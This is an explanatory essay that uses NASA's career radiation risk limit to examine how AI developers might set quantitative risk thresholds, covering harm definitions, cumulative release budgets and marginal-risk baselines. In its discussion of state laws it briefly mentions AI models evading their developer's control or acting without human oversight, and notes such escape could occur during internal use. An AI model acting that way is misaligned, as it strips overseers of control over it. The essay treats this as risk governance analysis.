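# Setting a risk threshold for AI deployment: lessons from NASA's career radiation limit

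## NASA's career radiation limit and the question it raises for AI

NASA limits the radiation that an astronaut may receive over a career, because radiation in space can cause a fatal cancer years after the flight. From the 2000s until January 2022, the agency expressed this limit as a probability of death. Its crew health standard, NASA-STD-3001, stated that an astronaut's planned career exposure "shall not exceed 3 percent Risk of Exposure-Induced Death (REID)" from cancer "at a 95 percent confidence level" (NASA, 2015). NASA then replaced this rule with a single dose limit of 600 millisieverts for every astronaut. The old rule is still useful to study because it set both how much risk of a grave harm NASA would accept and how sure it wanted to be that the risk was within that limit. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face the same two decisions when they release a system.

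The rule limited an astronaut's risk of dying from a cancer caused by radiation to 3 percent. It covered a whole career, so NASA added up the doses from every flight, although the death itself might come decades after the last one. NASA knew that its estimate of the risk could be well off, so it required 95 percent confidence that the true risk would stay under 3 percent. The rule applied to "planned" exposure, which meant that NASA checked the expected dose before a flight, when it could still keep an astronaut on the ground.

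### Why space radiation causes cancer years later

On long missions, most of the hazard comes from galactic cosmic rays. These are atomic nuclei, from hydrogen up to nickel and beyond, that have lost their electrons and arrive constantly from all directions. The Sun adds occasional bursts of protons that last for hours or days, and spacecraft near the Earth also cross belts of protons trapped in its magnetic field. NASA's *Design for Ionizing Radiation Protection* (2023) puts the average reduction from shielding at 50 percent for solar protons but only 7 percent for cosmic rays, whose nuclei break up in the shield and produce further radiation behind it.

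A very large dose of radiation makes a person ill within hours or days, and NASA has separate short-term limits to prevent that. Cancer develops more slowly. A particle that crosses a cell can break its DNA. The cell usually repairs the break or dies, but occasionally it joins the wrong ends, survives, and passes the error on when it divides. Over the years, one of its descendants may pick up further mutations and start a tumour.

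NASA cannot count the deaths that spaceflight has caused among its astronauts, because a tumour does not show whether radiation caused it. There are also few astronauts, so the agency has to calculate a probability instead. *NASA Space Cancer Risk Model 2025* (Slaba, Werneth and colleagues, 2026) describes the model it uses, which starts from the health records of Japanese atomic bomb survivors. The model then adjusts for the difference between the survivors' exposure to a single flash, mostly of gamma rays, and astronauts' long, slow exposure to a mixture of radiation that includes heavy nuclei.

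### Effective dose and REID

Effective dose measures the exposure. The calculation begins with D, the energy that radiation leaves in each kilogram of an organ. It multiplies D by a quality factor, Q, because a heavy nucleus does more damage than a gamma ray that leaves the same energy behind. A weight, w, then allows for how much each organ contributes to the body's total cancer risk:

effective dose = the sum, over all organs, of w × Q × D

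Radiation doses are given here in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. The National Academies' *Space Radiation and Astronaut Health* (2021), a review that NASA sponsored before it changed the rule, gives the international limit for radiation workers on Earth as 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years. NASA's *Human Performance*, the online text of the present standard, puts the dose from cosmic rays at 1.5 mSv a day when they are strongest in the solar cycle. At that rate, an astronaut in deep space without shielding would receive 20 mSv in about two weeks.

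Risk of exposure-induced death, or REID, is the probability that a person will eventually die of a cancer caused by a given radiation exposure. In the National Academies' illustration, a REID of 3 percent means that about three astronauts in a group of 100 will die of such a cancer, in addition to the cancer deaths expected in the group anyway.

The REID from a given dose depends on the astronaut's age and sex. Younger astronauts have more years ahead in which a tumour can develop. Women live longer on average and are more likely to develop some radiation-induced cancers, including breast cancer. NASA calculated that, on a mission of up to a year, an average American woman of 30 would reach a REID of 3 percent at 440 mSv and an average man of 60 at 900 mSv, before any allowance for uncertainty. The same risk limit therefore produced different dose limits for different astronauts. With the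 95 percent confidence level applied, the National Academies estimated that these limits ranged from roughly 180 mSv for a woman of 30 to 700 mSv for a man of 60.

### What "95 percent confidence" meant

Scientists know many of the inputs to NASA's model only roughly. The largest uncertainty is in the quality factor, which describes how much more harm heavy nuclei do than gamma rays at the same dose. Scientists are also unsure whether a dose does less harm when it is received slowly, and how well data from survivors of the atomic bombings in Japan apply to American astronauts today. The model therefore produces a range of REID values for each astronaut.

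A computer can calculate the same astronaut's REID a thousand times, each time drawing a new plausible value for every uncertain input. The results form the risk distribution, which is the spread of values that the true risk might have, given what nobody yet knows. When the results are sorted from lowest to highest, the 97.5th percentile is the 975th result, with only 25 above it. The mean is the sum of all the results divided by a thousand. Likely values come up more often and so count for more, but a few very high results can still pull the mean up.

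NASA's rule concerned a card near the top of the row. The National Academies' committee traced the calculation and found that NASA used the 97.5th percentile. A reader might instead assume the card at place 950 from the phrase "95 percent confidence level," but the 95 percent refers to the interval that holds the middle 95 percent of the cards, with 2.5 percent on each side. The 97.5th percentile is the upper end of that interval, and a high percentile used in this way is called an upper confidence limit. To keep the upper confidence limit below 3 percent, NASA in practice used an administrative limit of 1 percent REID.

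The distance between the mean and the upper limit can be large. For a woman of 35 who has never smoked, Slaba and colleagues calculate that a dose of 661 mSv gives a mean REID of 3 percent and an upper 95 percent confidence bound of 7.5 percent. That dose is the most she could receive under a rule that limits the mean to 3 percent. The old rule applied the same 3 percent limit to the upper bound, so it would have stopped her at a far lower dose.

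### From 1970 to the present limit

The first long-lived limit was a dose of 400 rem (4,000 mSv), which a National Academies committee proposed in 1970 and NASA used until 1989. The committee expected that dose to about double a man's natural chance of cancer between the ages of 35 and 55; NASA then had only male astronauts. In 1989 the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), an American advisory body, recommended a lifetime risk limit of 3 percent, based on a comparison with other jobs. NASA added the confidence requirement in the 2000s, when it also issued the first edition of NASA-STD-3001, and the NCRP endorsed the combined wording in 2014. On 5 January 2022 NASA approved Revision B of the standard (NASA, 2022), which requires that an astronaut's total career effective dose from spaceflight "shall be less than 600 mSv", whatever the astronaut's age or sex. NASA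 derived the 600 mSv from a mean REID of 3 percent for a woman of 35, and so moved from the upper end of the risk distribution to its average.

The 3 percent risk limit stayed the same through every revision after 1989, but the dose it permitted changed a great deal. According to *History of the development of radiation protection standards for space activities*, the NCRP's original 3 percent limit allowed 1,000 mSv for a woman who started flying at 25. By 2021, the same percentage allowed a woman of 30 less than a fifth of that. Higher estimates of the harm per unit of dose explain part of the drop, and the requirement to be confident that the risk was below the limit explains much of the rest.

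NASA has revised the standard once since then, approving Revision C on 15 September 2023 and keeping the 600 mSv limit (NASA, 2023). Revision C is still the edition in NASA's catalogue. In August 2026 Slaba and colleagues recommended that NASA adopt the updated quality factor and organ weights behind their figure of 661 mSv, which is about a tenth above the present limit. In the standard, NASA advises against updating the model unless the dose that corresponds to a 3 percent mean REID changes by 30 percent, so by that test the limit can stay where it is. Astronauts on long stays on the Moon or journeys to Mars will probably exceed the limit.

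### The question for AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI systems face a comparable decision about a very different hazard. Some of the harms that they and outside researchers worry about are catastrophic, meaning that one event or chain of events harms very many people. One example is an epidemic that kills thousands, started by someone who used a model to help engineer the pathogen. No developer can show that the chance of such an event is zero, so a developer that releases a system accepts some probability of it, whether or not anyone has written that probability down.

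Most published AI safety policies rely on capability thresholds and do not state a risk threshold. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers specified safeguards. For instance, once a model can give a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, a policy might require the developer to guard the model against theft and block dangerous answers before release. A risk threshold is a stated probability of a stated harm above which the developer may not deploy the system. Its form would be close to that of NASA's old rule. It would limit the probability that the system contributes to an event with more than a set number of deaths within a set number of years, and it would state how confident the developer must be that the probability is below that limit.

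NASA has also used limits of this form outside radiation. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett et al., 2014) describes agency-wide thresholds for the maximum tolerable risk to a crew, which define "safe enough" for spacecraft designers.

Developers have a good practical reason to prefer capability thresholds. A company can test this month whether its model gives useful help with a pathogen, but nobody has an accepted method for calculating the probability of a catastrophe. However, a capability threshold determines when to add safeguards without specifying how much risk remains once they are in place. Two companies with the same threshold and safeguards could publish similar policies even if one privately put the remaining risk at one in a hundred and the other at one in a million.

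NASA's present limit, a dose of 600 mSv, is also a stand-in for risk. The agency uses it because it can measure and project a dose. NASA published both the 3 percent risk behind the limit and the model that connects the two, so a critic can dispute either one and work out how the limit would change. A typical AI policy states no probability behind its capability thresholds, so a critic can't do the same there. It is less clear whether a developer could supply a trustworthy probability, since NASA had decades of health records to draw on.

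A developer who wanted to write a limit of NASA's kind would have to take six steps, in this order:

1. **Define the harm.** NASA chose death from cancer and counted exposure over a career. A developer has to say how many deaths, or how much damage, make a catastrophe, and whether the limit covers one model, one year or everything the company releases.
2. **Choose the number.** Some ground has to support it, as the comparison with other jobs supported the 3 percent in 1989.
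3. **Allow for who bears the risk.** An astronaut is an employee who learns of the hazard and can decline the flight. Most of the people whom an AI catastrophe would harm have had no such choice, and a figure that is tolerable for a volunteer may be far too high for them.
4. **Estimate the risk.** The estimate has to come with its spread, and for AI there is no equivalent of the bomb survivors to anchor it.
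5. **Choose the confidence level.** The developer decides whether the mean has to lie below the number, or a value near the top of the risk distribution.
6. **Make it checkable.** Astronauts wear dosimeters, and NASA can add the reading to the dose it projects for the next flight. A developer needs some quantity that its own staff, and preferably outsiders, can measure before each release.

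## Defining the harm and the period the limit covers

A limit such as 3 percent has meaning only for a specified harm and period. When NASA adopted REID, it defined the harm as death from cancer and the period as the time from an astronaut's first flight to the end of her life. Under some other definitions, the same 3 percent limit would have grounded astronauts whom NASA's rule allowed to fly. A developer who sets a risk threshold for AI also has to define the harm and the period, and either choice can change how much risk the threshold permits by a factor of two or more.

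### What REID covers and leaves out

REID covers deaths from a single cause, up to an assumed maximum age (Huff, Plante and colleagues, 2022, *Cardiovascular Disease Risk Modeling for Astronauts*). For NASA's limit, that cause is radiation-induced cancer. The total therefore excludes astronauts who develop cancer and recover, as well as deaths from radiation-induced heart disease, launch accidents and other flight hazards.

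Restricting the limit to cancer can change whether an astronaut meets it. Cucinotta (2014), in *Space Radiation Risks for Astronauts on Multiple International Space Station Missions*, calculated that including heart and circulatory disease would raise REID by about 40 percent on average. In one of the paper's cases, a woman who has never smoked spends six months on the space station at age 40 and a year there at 45. Her upper confidence limit is 2.79 percent for cancer alone, which meets the old rule, but 3.29 percent when circulatory disease is included, which does not. In 2022 NASA's model still had no term for heart disease, and Huff and colleagues were proposing a way to add one.

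REID also measures the risk to one person. If each of four crew members has a REID of 3 percent, the chance that at least one of them dies of a radiation-induced cancer is 1 − 0.97^4, or about 11 percent. NASA's career limit does not cap this combined risk or the number of astronauts who fly.

### The life-table calculation

A life table lists the chance that a person alive today will still be alive at each later age. To calculate REID, NASA's cancer model takes the astronaut's remaining years one at a time. For each year it estimates how much the radiation has raised her rate of death from cancer, multiplies that by her chance of living to that age, and adds the result to a running total:

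REID = the sum, over every age a after the exposure, of m(a) × S(a)

Here m(a) is the extra cancer death rate at age a, and S(a) is the chance of being alive at that age. Suppose radiation raises an astronaut's risk of dying of cancer at 70 by 1 in 1,000, and she has an 85 percent chance of reaching 70. That year adds 0.001 × 0.85, or 0.085 percent, to her REID. Thirty-five such years would bring her REID to about 3 percent.

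The extra rate m(a) is a sum over organs and missions. Cucinotta gives each mission a contribution that depends on the astronaut's age when she flew and begins after a delay of at least five years for solid tumours and two for leukaemia.

Because of S(a), REID depends on everything else that might kill the astronaut. Someone who dies of a stroke at 60 can't die of a radiation-induced cancer at 75, so a person with a shorter life expectancy has a lower REID from the same dose. The effect is small for astronauts. When Cucinotta adds circulatory disease to the calculation, the part of REID that comes from cancer falls by about 2 percent.

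The word "extra" in the definition of m(a) also implies a baseline, which is the same astronaut with no exposure in space. This baseline does not change during her career. When NASA considers her for a third flight, it adds the new dose to the doses from the first two, and does not treat the risk she already carries as part of the baseline.

### Incidence, years of life and survival

If NASA had wanted to limit illness as well as death, it could have used the risk of exposure-induced cancer (REIC). The calculation is the same except that the rate of new cancers replaces the rate of cancer deaths. Walsh, Hafner and colleagues (2021), in *A bespoke health risk assessment methodology for the radiation protection of astronauts*, estimate that about 49 percent of these cancers are fatal, so they convert NASA's 3 percent limit on deaths into a 6.1 percent limit on cases. A 3 percent limit on REIC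 would therefore be about twice as strict as NASA's limit.

Measuring years of life lost would have taken into account when the death occurs. REID gives the same weight to a leukaemia that kills at 55 and a bladder cancer that kills at 85. Cucinotta estimates that a fatal radiation-induced cancer shortens an astronaut's life by about 15 years on average, a leukaemia by about 23, and a death from circulatory disease by nine or ten. At a REID of 3 percent, the expected loss is 0.03 × 15 years, or about five months. Years of life lost is most useful for comparing radiation with accidents. An astronaut who dies at launch in her forties loses several decades, so a 1 percent chance of that is a greater expected loss than a 1 percent chance of a fatal cancer in old age.

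Walsh and colleagues, a European group that includes staff of the European Space Agency, prefer a measure called radiation-attributed decrease of survival (RADS). In their version it is the drop in an astronaut's chance of staying free of cancer up to a chosen age:

RADS = 1 − exp(−H)

H is the sum of the extra cancer rates from the end of the delay after exposure up to that age. The formula doesn't include S(a), so it doesn't rely on life tables, which describe the general population, whereas astronauts are unusually healthy. A lifetime calculation must also assume that today's death rates will hold for decades. For a 1,000-day Mars mission at about age 40, with a dose of 1,070 mSv, Walsh and colleagues calculate a RADS at 65 of 5.8 percent for women and 4.2 percent for men.

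Because RADS doesn't use a life table, somebody has to choose the age at which the count ends. After a dose of 1 gray at age 40 (a gray is one joule of energy per kilogram of tissue), a woman's RADS for solid cancers is 4.9 percent at 65 and 10.1 percent at 80. An agency could therefore cut the reported risk by about half by ending the count at a retirement age of 65 instead of at 80.

### Which AI harms count

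American state law supplies the nearest thing to an official definition of catastrophic harm from AI. Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

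- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

An earlier version of California's bill set the threshold at more than 100 victims, according to the California Assembly's analysis, but legislators had lowered it to 50 by September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used the term "critical harm", which the National Law Review summarised as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. New York amended the act in March 2026, before it took effect, and the text published by the New York State Senate now has California's definition almost word for word.

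A developer could use this definition in a risk threshold, but its coverage is odd in places. An incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody counts as catastrophic, so on this point the law is closer to REIC than to REID. Sixty deaths count if they occur in one attack but not if they occur in sixty unconnected incidents. The definition also covers only certain model behaviours, much as NASA's limit covers only cancer, so it would exclude a model whose faulty medical advice harmed thousands of patients one at a time. A risk threshold also needs a probability, which the statutes don't give, since they require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

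A bigger problem is that a single threshold of 50 casualties puts a factory explosion and a global pandemic in the same class. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that thresholds in other industries more often combine several pairs of likelihood and severity. For example, a developer might tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event with more than 50 casualties, but only a 1 in 10 million chance of one with more than a million. Using several pairs gives worse outcomes more weight, as counting years of life lost would for radiation.

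Koessler and colleagues also allow thresholds on an event earlier in the chain, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. Evaluators may find that easier to estimate than deaths. But if the definition of the harm changes, the threshold has to change too. Walsh and colleagues' limit rose from 3 to 6.1 percent when they switched from cancer deaths to cancer cases. They could work out the conversion from cancer records, but nobody has records showing what share of acquired bioweapons lead to mass death.

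The definition must also specify whether use inside the company counts. Both state laws define catastrophic risk to cover a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. They use "deploy" only for giving a model to outsiders, so the definition includes internal use. A threshold that applied only at public release would be narrower than the law. It would also come late, because a model could evade its developer's control before any customer had used it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and outsiders know much less about how companies decide to do so. The simplest remedy is to treat the start of extensive internal use as a release.

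### Release, year or programme

Regulators elsewhere usually set limits per unit of activity. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) restates the aviation figure as one catastrophic event in 114,155 aircraft-years. These limits cap the risk per unit of activity but not the total risk. If airlines fly twice as many hours, the expected number of such failures doubles even though every airline still complies with the limit.

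A yearly limit avoids two problems with a limit per release, even though the release is the natural unit for AI developers because that is when they decide whether to go ahead. A limit per release ignores how long the model stays in use, and a company can split one large step in capability into several small ones that each pass. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives an example of the kind of estimate a yearly limit would need, in which evaluators can be 90 percent confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion once a model scores above a certain level on a benchmark.

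Yearly limits also have a gap, because they reset every January. A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but once it has published a model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a copy), it cannot make them unavailable again, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses. The risk from such a release continues into every later year, much as the dose from an early flight still counts toward an astronaut's career total.

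NASA avoided both problems by limiting risk over the whole career. In another of Cucinotta's cases, a woman makes three flights to the space station, at ages 40, 45 and 50, and spends two years there in total. No single flight would take the upper confidence limit on her risk past 3 percent, but the three together do. She could therefore make all three under a limit of 3 percent per mission, but not under the career limit.

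The same thing happens with AI releases. Suppose that a developer accepts a 0.1 percent chance that any one release contributes to a catastrophe, by whatever definition it has chosen, and makes 30 releases. If the releases are independent, the chance of getting through all of them safely is 0.999 multiplied by itself 30 times, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999^30 = 0.0296, or about 3 percent.

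A risk of 1 in 1,000 has become about 1 in 33, although the developer kept to its limit every time.

Real releases from one company are not independent, because they share training methods, safeguards and staff. This overlap lowers the total risk. If a single hidden flaw accounted for all the risk, and caused a catastrophe either in every release or in none, the total would stay at 0.1 percent. Shared mistakes in the estimates are more worrying. If the developer's method understates the risk of every release tenfold, the true total is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 percent. Cucinotta's model allows for such mistakes. In each simulated career, it uses one value for the harmfulness of heavy nuclei on all the astronaut's flights, because a mistake in that value would affect every flight.

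Under a career-style budget, the developer sets the total risk first and then counts each release's risk against it. A release with a 1 percent risk would use up about a third of a 3 percent budget. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar budget for a single AI system, divided among its datasets, hardware and models. The same method would work across releases, and it should also combine different types of harm, because a model that just meets separate limits of 0.1 percent for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control may carry a total risk of nearly 0.3 percent. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' safety frameworks tend to judge such risks one at a time and often have no explicit rule for combining them.

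Unlike an astronaut's career, a developer's model releases may continue indefinitely, so any fixed risk budget would eventually run out. The developer therefore has to name a period, perhaps ten years, and say what happens when it ends. A short period makes the risk look small, as an early end age does in RADS.

### Total and marginal risk

If five developers each make 30 releases, and each release has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^150, or about 14 percent. Each company can truthfully report 3 percent for its own releases, so no company's risk budget shows the combined 14 percent. Many companies use measures that capture even less of the total risk.

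*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes absolute risk, which is the total, from marginal risk, which is the amount a model adds to some baseline. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure, and GovAI considers it a sensible approach in general. The difficulty is choosing the baseline, which could be human performance, the state of the world in an earlier year, the company's previous model, or the models competitors already offer.

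In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) group the baselines for marginal risk into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers do not consistently specify which type they use. Microsoft's framework uses a post-AI baseline, since it considers what a model adds to "currently available tools and information", including other companies' open-weight models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

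A post-AI baseline lets the total risk climb. Suppose that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is 1 percent before any AI model is available, and that every developer promises to add no more than 0.1 percentage points with each release. Company A releases a model that raises the chance to 1.1 percent. Company B uses that as its baseline and releases a model that raises the chance to 1.2 percent. Company C's model raises it to 1.3 percent, and A's next model raises it to 1.4 percent. After 30 such releases the chance is 4 percent, four times the original, though every company has kept its promise. If they had all measured from the original 1 percent, B's release would have exceeded the limit.

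*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* warns that using existing models as a baseline could make the overall risk from AI grow exponentially. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes the same process as a gradual normalisation of intolerable risks. Some companies have gone further and reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI explains their reasoning, which is that this would not meaningfully raise the total risk, but argues that it could. An attacker can turn to the second unprotected model if the first company repairs or withdraws its own, and a third company can cite it as another precedent.

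Developers still have a reasonable case for using marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that if a capability is already cheap and easy to get, keeping one more model off the market prevents little harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that a fixed historical standard could handicap a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. European transport regulators also compare new systems with old ones. Under the GAMAB principle, which Ziosi and colleagues cite, a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. But GAMAB allows no increase in risk, and a new AI model joins those already in circulation, whereas a new railway signalling system normally replaces the old one.

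A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, argues that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter gives a counterexample in which three developers are each independently 80 percent likely to cause a disaster. The total risk is then 99.2 percent, and it would still be 96 percent if one of them stopped, so each has a marginal risk of only about 3 percentage points. The post's rule of thumb does hold when the risks are small. If one of the five developers above dropped out, the total would fall from 14 to about 11 percent, a drop of close to a fifth. But the commenter's example counts against marginal limits more than it helps them, because it means that such a limit allows a developer to do more when its rivals are more reckless.

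The two state laws contain a narrow version of a better rule. They exclude the risk from information that a model provides if the public can already get it in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a website, but not to a rival's chatbot. REID follows the same principle. It leaves out the cancers that would have occurred anyway, but its baseline is a person who never flew, so every flight adds to the total.

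A developer can adopt a fixed baseline and a running total by itself, but it can't control how much other companies add to the total risk. To keep five developers with 30 releases each to a combined 3 percent, every release would have to stay near 0.02 percent, a fifth of the level that would be enough for one developer's 30 releases alone. Somebody would have to divide the total among the developers and hold them to their shares, which is one reason to agree with Koessler and colleagues that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

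## Choosing the number: the grounds for NASA's 3 percent

Once a developer has defined the harm and the period, it has to decide how much of that harm to tolerate, which no experiment can settle. Francis Cucinotta and Marco Durante write in NASA's *Risk of Radiation Carcinogenesis* (2009), a chapter in the agency's review of health risks to astronauts, that acceptable levels of risk "must be guided by societal or ethical norms". NASA's advisers applied those norms by finding a risk that people already accepted and allowing astronauts about the same. They have changed the comparison several times since 1970. The limit has remained at 3 percent since 1989, although one of the comparisons that first supported it would now give a figure less than half as high.

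### A doubling of natural cancer

In 1967 a National Academies report advising NASA described the likely effects of various radiation doses but recommended no "permissible" dose, because a limit might jeopardise a mission. The committee that followed in 1970 compared the cancer risk from radiation with the natural risk. It estimated that 382 rem would double a man's natural cancer risk over 20 years, and rounded this up to 400 rem (4,000 mSv).

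The committee called this a reference risk, not a limit. It thought NASA might accept more risk on a flight to another planet and less on a space station. But NASA enforced the 400 rem as a limit on every mission.

Meanwhile, NASA kept the 400 rem limit even as the estimates of harm behind it rose. In 1970 scientists believed leukaemia was the main danger, but as the atomic bomb survivors aged, solid tumours proved more likely. *Radiation protection guidelines for space missions*, a conference paper from NASA and Oak Ridge National Laboratory written during the revision that followed, acknowledges that the 1970 method would by then have given a considerably lower limit. At the rough figure of 5 percent per 1,000 mSv that radiation protection bodies now use, 400 rem (4,000 mSv) carries a risk of about 20 percent.

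### Deaths in other jobs

For the revision, the NCRP compared astronauts with other workers. In Report No. 98 (1989), it sorted occupations into safe, less safe and most hazardous. It ruled out a comparison with the most hazardous jobs because astronauts already face many dangers besides radiation. In the "less safe" industries, such as agriculture and construction, a worker's lifetime risk of a fatal accident was 2 to 5 percent. The National Academies quote the NCRP's view that a comparison at about 3 percent "seems the most reasonable".

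The NCRP also considered people who work with radiation on the ground. Their limit was then 50 mSv a year, so a worker could in principle receive 2,500 mSv over 50 years. By the estimates of the time, that dose carried a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer, so NASA's 3 percent limit was stricter than the rule for nuclear plant workers.

These comparisons explain why the limit is a few percent instead of 0.3 or 30 percent. They give much less reason to choose 3 over 2 or 4, since all three fall within the range of 2 to 5 percent. The NCRP had to use judgement to pick a number in that range.

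The less safe industries then became safer. Cucinotta and Durante give the risk of dying at work over a 40-year career, using death rates from the National Safety Council, an American non-profit body:

| Industry | 1977 | 1987 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Mining | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Construction | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Transportation | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
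| Government | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| All workers | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

In 2002, 2.9 of every 10,000 miners died at work, and 40 years at that rate comes to 116 deaths per 10,000 miners, or about 1.2 percent.

On these figures, the comparison was already weak when the NCRP made it. None of the four less safe industries (the top four rows) reached 3 percent in 1987, and their average was 1.5 percent. The NCRP may have used older data or assumed longer careers. By 2002 the average was about 0.8 percent. The choice of group affects the result even more than the year does. Astronauts are government employees, and a comparison with other government workers would have given 0.1 percent.

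### Ground workers, and then smokers

In *Report No. 132* (2000), which updated the 1989 recommendations, the NCRP conceded that the comparison with less safe industries was no longer viable. It kept the 3 percent but justified it instead by the limits for radiation workers on the ground. Reviewers had already argued for this change at the NCRP's *Acceptability of Risk from Radiation* (1996), a symposium on human spaceflight chaired by the risk researcher Paul Slovic. By then the American career limit for ground workers was 10 mSv times the worker's age, and the NCRP estimated that a worker who reached it would have a lifetime risk of about 3 percent.

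In 1989, comparison with accidents in other jobs gave a limit of about 3 percent, and comparison with radiation work gave 5 percent. Around 2000, the same comparisons gave about 1 percent and 3 percent. Both times, the NCRP gave most weight to the comparison that produced 3 percent. It had a respectable reason the second time, because radiation workers face the same kind of harm as astronauts and regulators had tightened the workers' limits as estimates of that harm rose. But an adviser who simply wanted to keep the old number would have made the same choice.

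Astronauts got more protection in 2000 only because higher estimates of the harm from a given dose lowered the dose that corresponds to 3 percent. For a woman of 35 with a ten-year career, that dose fell from 1,750 to 600 mSv.

Cucinotta and Durante also mention the widely held view that the social and scientific benefits of spaceflight justify a 3 percent risk in low Earth orbit. Unlike a comparison with mining, a benefit gives a reason to take a risk. But it is much harder to derive a number from a benefit, and nobody has calculated a benefit from spaceflight that would make a 3 percent risk worthwhile and a 4 percent risk too high.

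When a National Academies committee reviewed NASA's plans in 2021, it took the 3 percent as given because NASA had not asked about it. The committee still recommended that NASA independently analyze whether 3 percent was valid and publish its justification. It noted that the figure was higher than the risk in mining or construction. It estimated that the risk of a fatal injury in hazardous jobs was less than a tenth of 3 percent, but warned that the two were not directly comparable. The 2002 figures above suggest a smaller gap, with 3 percent between two and a half and six times the risk in those jobs.

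NASA has since offered another comparison, explaining in its 2023 brief on radiation protection that it set the 600 mSv limit and the 3 percent mean risk so as not to exceed the cancer risk from lifestyle factors such as smoking, lack of exercise and poor diet. That may be how the agency checked its present limit, but the 3 percent is much older and came from the NCRP's comparison with other jobs. The lifestyle comparison is also a weak test, because smoking is so dangerous that almost any employer could pass it. People may take such a risk in private, but that does not entitle an employer to add one of the same size.

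### The five approaches NASA compared

Cucinotta and Durante described five ways to decide on an acceptable risk and the problems they saw with each. The middle column shows roughly what each way would allow.

| Approach | What it would allow an astronaut | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Any dose | NASA's managers, astronauts' families and taxpayers would find it unacceptable |
| Deaths in less safe industries | About 3% in 1989; 0.5 to 1.2% on the 2002 figures | It would severely restrict work on the space station, and a fatal cancer costs fewer years of life than most deaths at work |
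| Cancer rates in the general population | A risk in proportion to the ordinary chance of dying of cancer | Most ordinary cancer deaths come after 70, so a radiation-induced one can cost many more years |
| A dose that doubles cancer risk over 20 years | 400 rem in 1970; much less on later estimates | It ignores deaths that come later in life |
| Ground radiation workers' limits | About 3% | Ground workers stay well below their limits, and scientists understand their radiation much better |

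The objection about years of life is a fair criticism of the second approach's comparison, because a cancer death and a mining death are not equivalent. The objection about the space station concerns only the limit that the comparison produces. Many astronauts who had flown on the space station or on the Russian station Mir already had a REID approaching 1 percent, so a limit of 0.8 percent could have ended careers after very few flights. NASA might reasonably conclude that its programme was worth a higher risk than mining, but it should then defend the 3 percent by citing the benefits of spaceflight.

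The objection to the last approach is serious. Radiation workers on the ground typically receive 1 to 2 mSv a year, or 40 to 80 mSv in 40 years. At 5 percent per 1,000 mSv, that is a risk of 0.2 to 0.4 percent. An astronaut who uses up her 3 percent allowance therefore takes about ten times the risk of a typical radiation worker, although their limits are similar. A six-month stay on the space station gives her about 100 mSv.

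NASA also borrowed only part of the ground standard. American radiation workers have a yearly limit as well as a career total, and according to the American Nuclear Society's *Deep Space*, crews would exceed the federal yearly limit after 128 days on the space station or 28 days in deep space. Ground workers receive less radiation than their limits allow, largely because of the duty to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Cucinotta and Durante stress that NASA has the same duty, and that one of its purposes is to stop people from treating limits as "tolerance values". Copying the limit without the duty would leave out the more protective part of the system.

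### The risk of losing the crew

NASA also sets an acceptable risk of losing the crew in an accident during a mission, which is 1 in 270. In *A Proposed Change to Astronaut Exposures Limits Is a Giant Leap Backwards*, Cucinotta, Schimmerling and colleagues (2021) used this figure to test the radiation limit. They reasoned that a 40-year-old loses about 40 years of life by dying in flight and about 15 by dying of a radiation-induced cancer, so the accident is roughly 2.5 times as bad. It also kills the whole crew of four to six. For a crew of four, the accident is therefore ten times as bad as one fatal cancer, and a 1 in 270 chance of it would be equivalent to about a 1 in 27 chance of a fatal cancer. That is close to the existing limit of 3 percent, or 1 in 33.

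They then used the comparison to argue for a lower limit. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had suggested that smart investment could reduce the risk of losing a crew to 1 in 750. The equivalent cancer risk would then be 1 in 75, or 1.3 percent.

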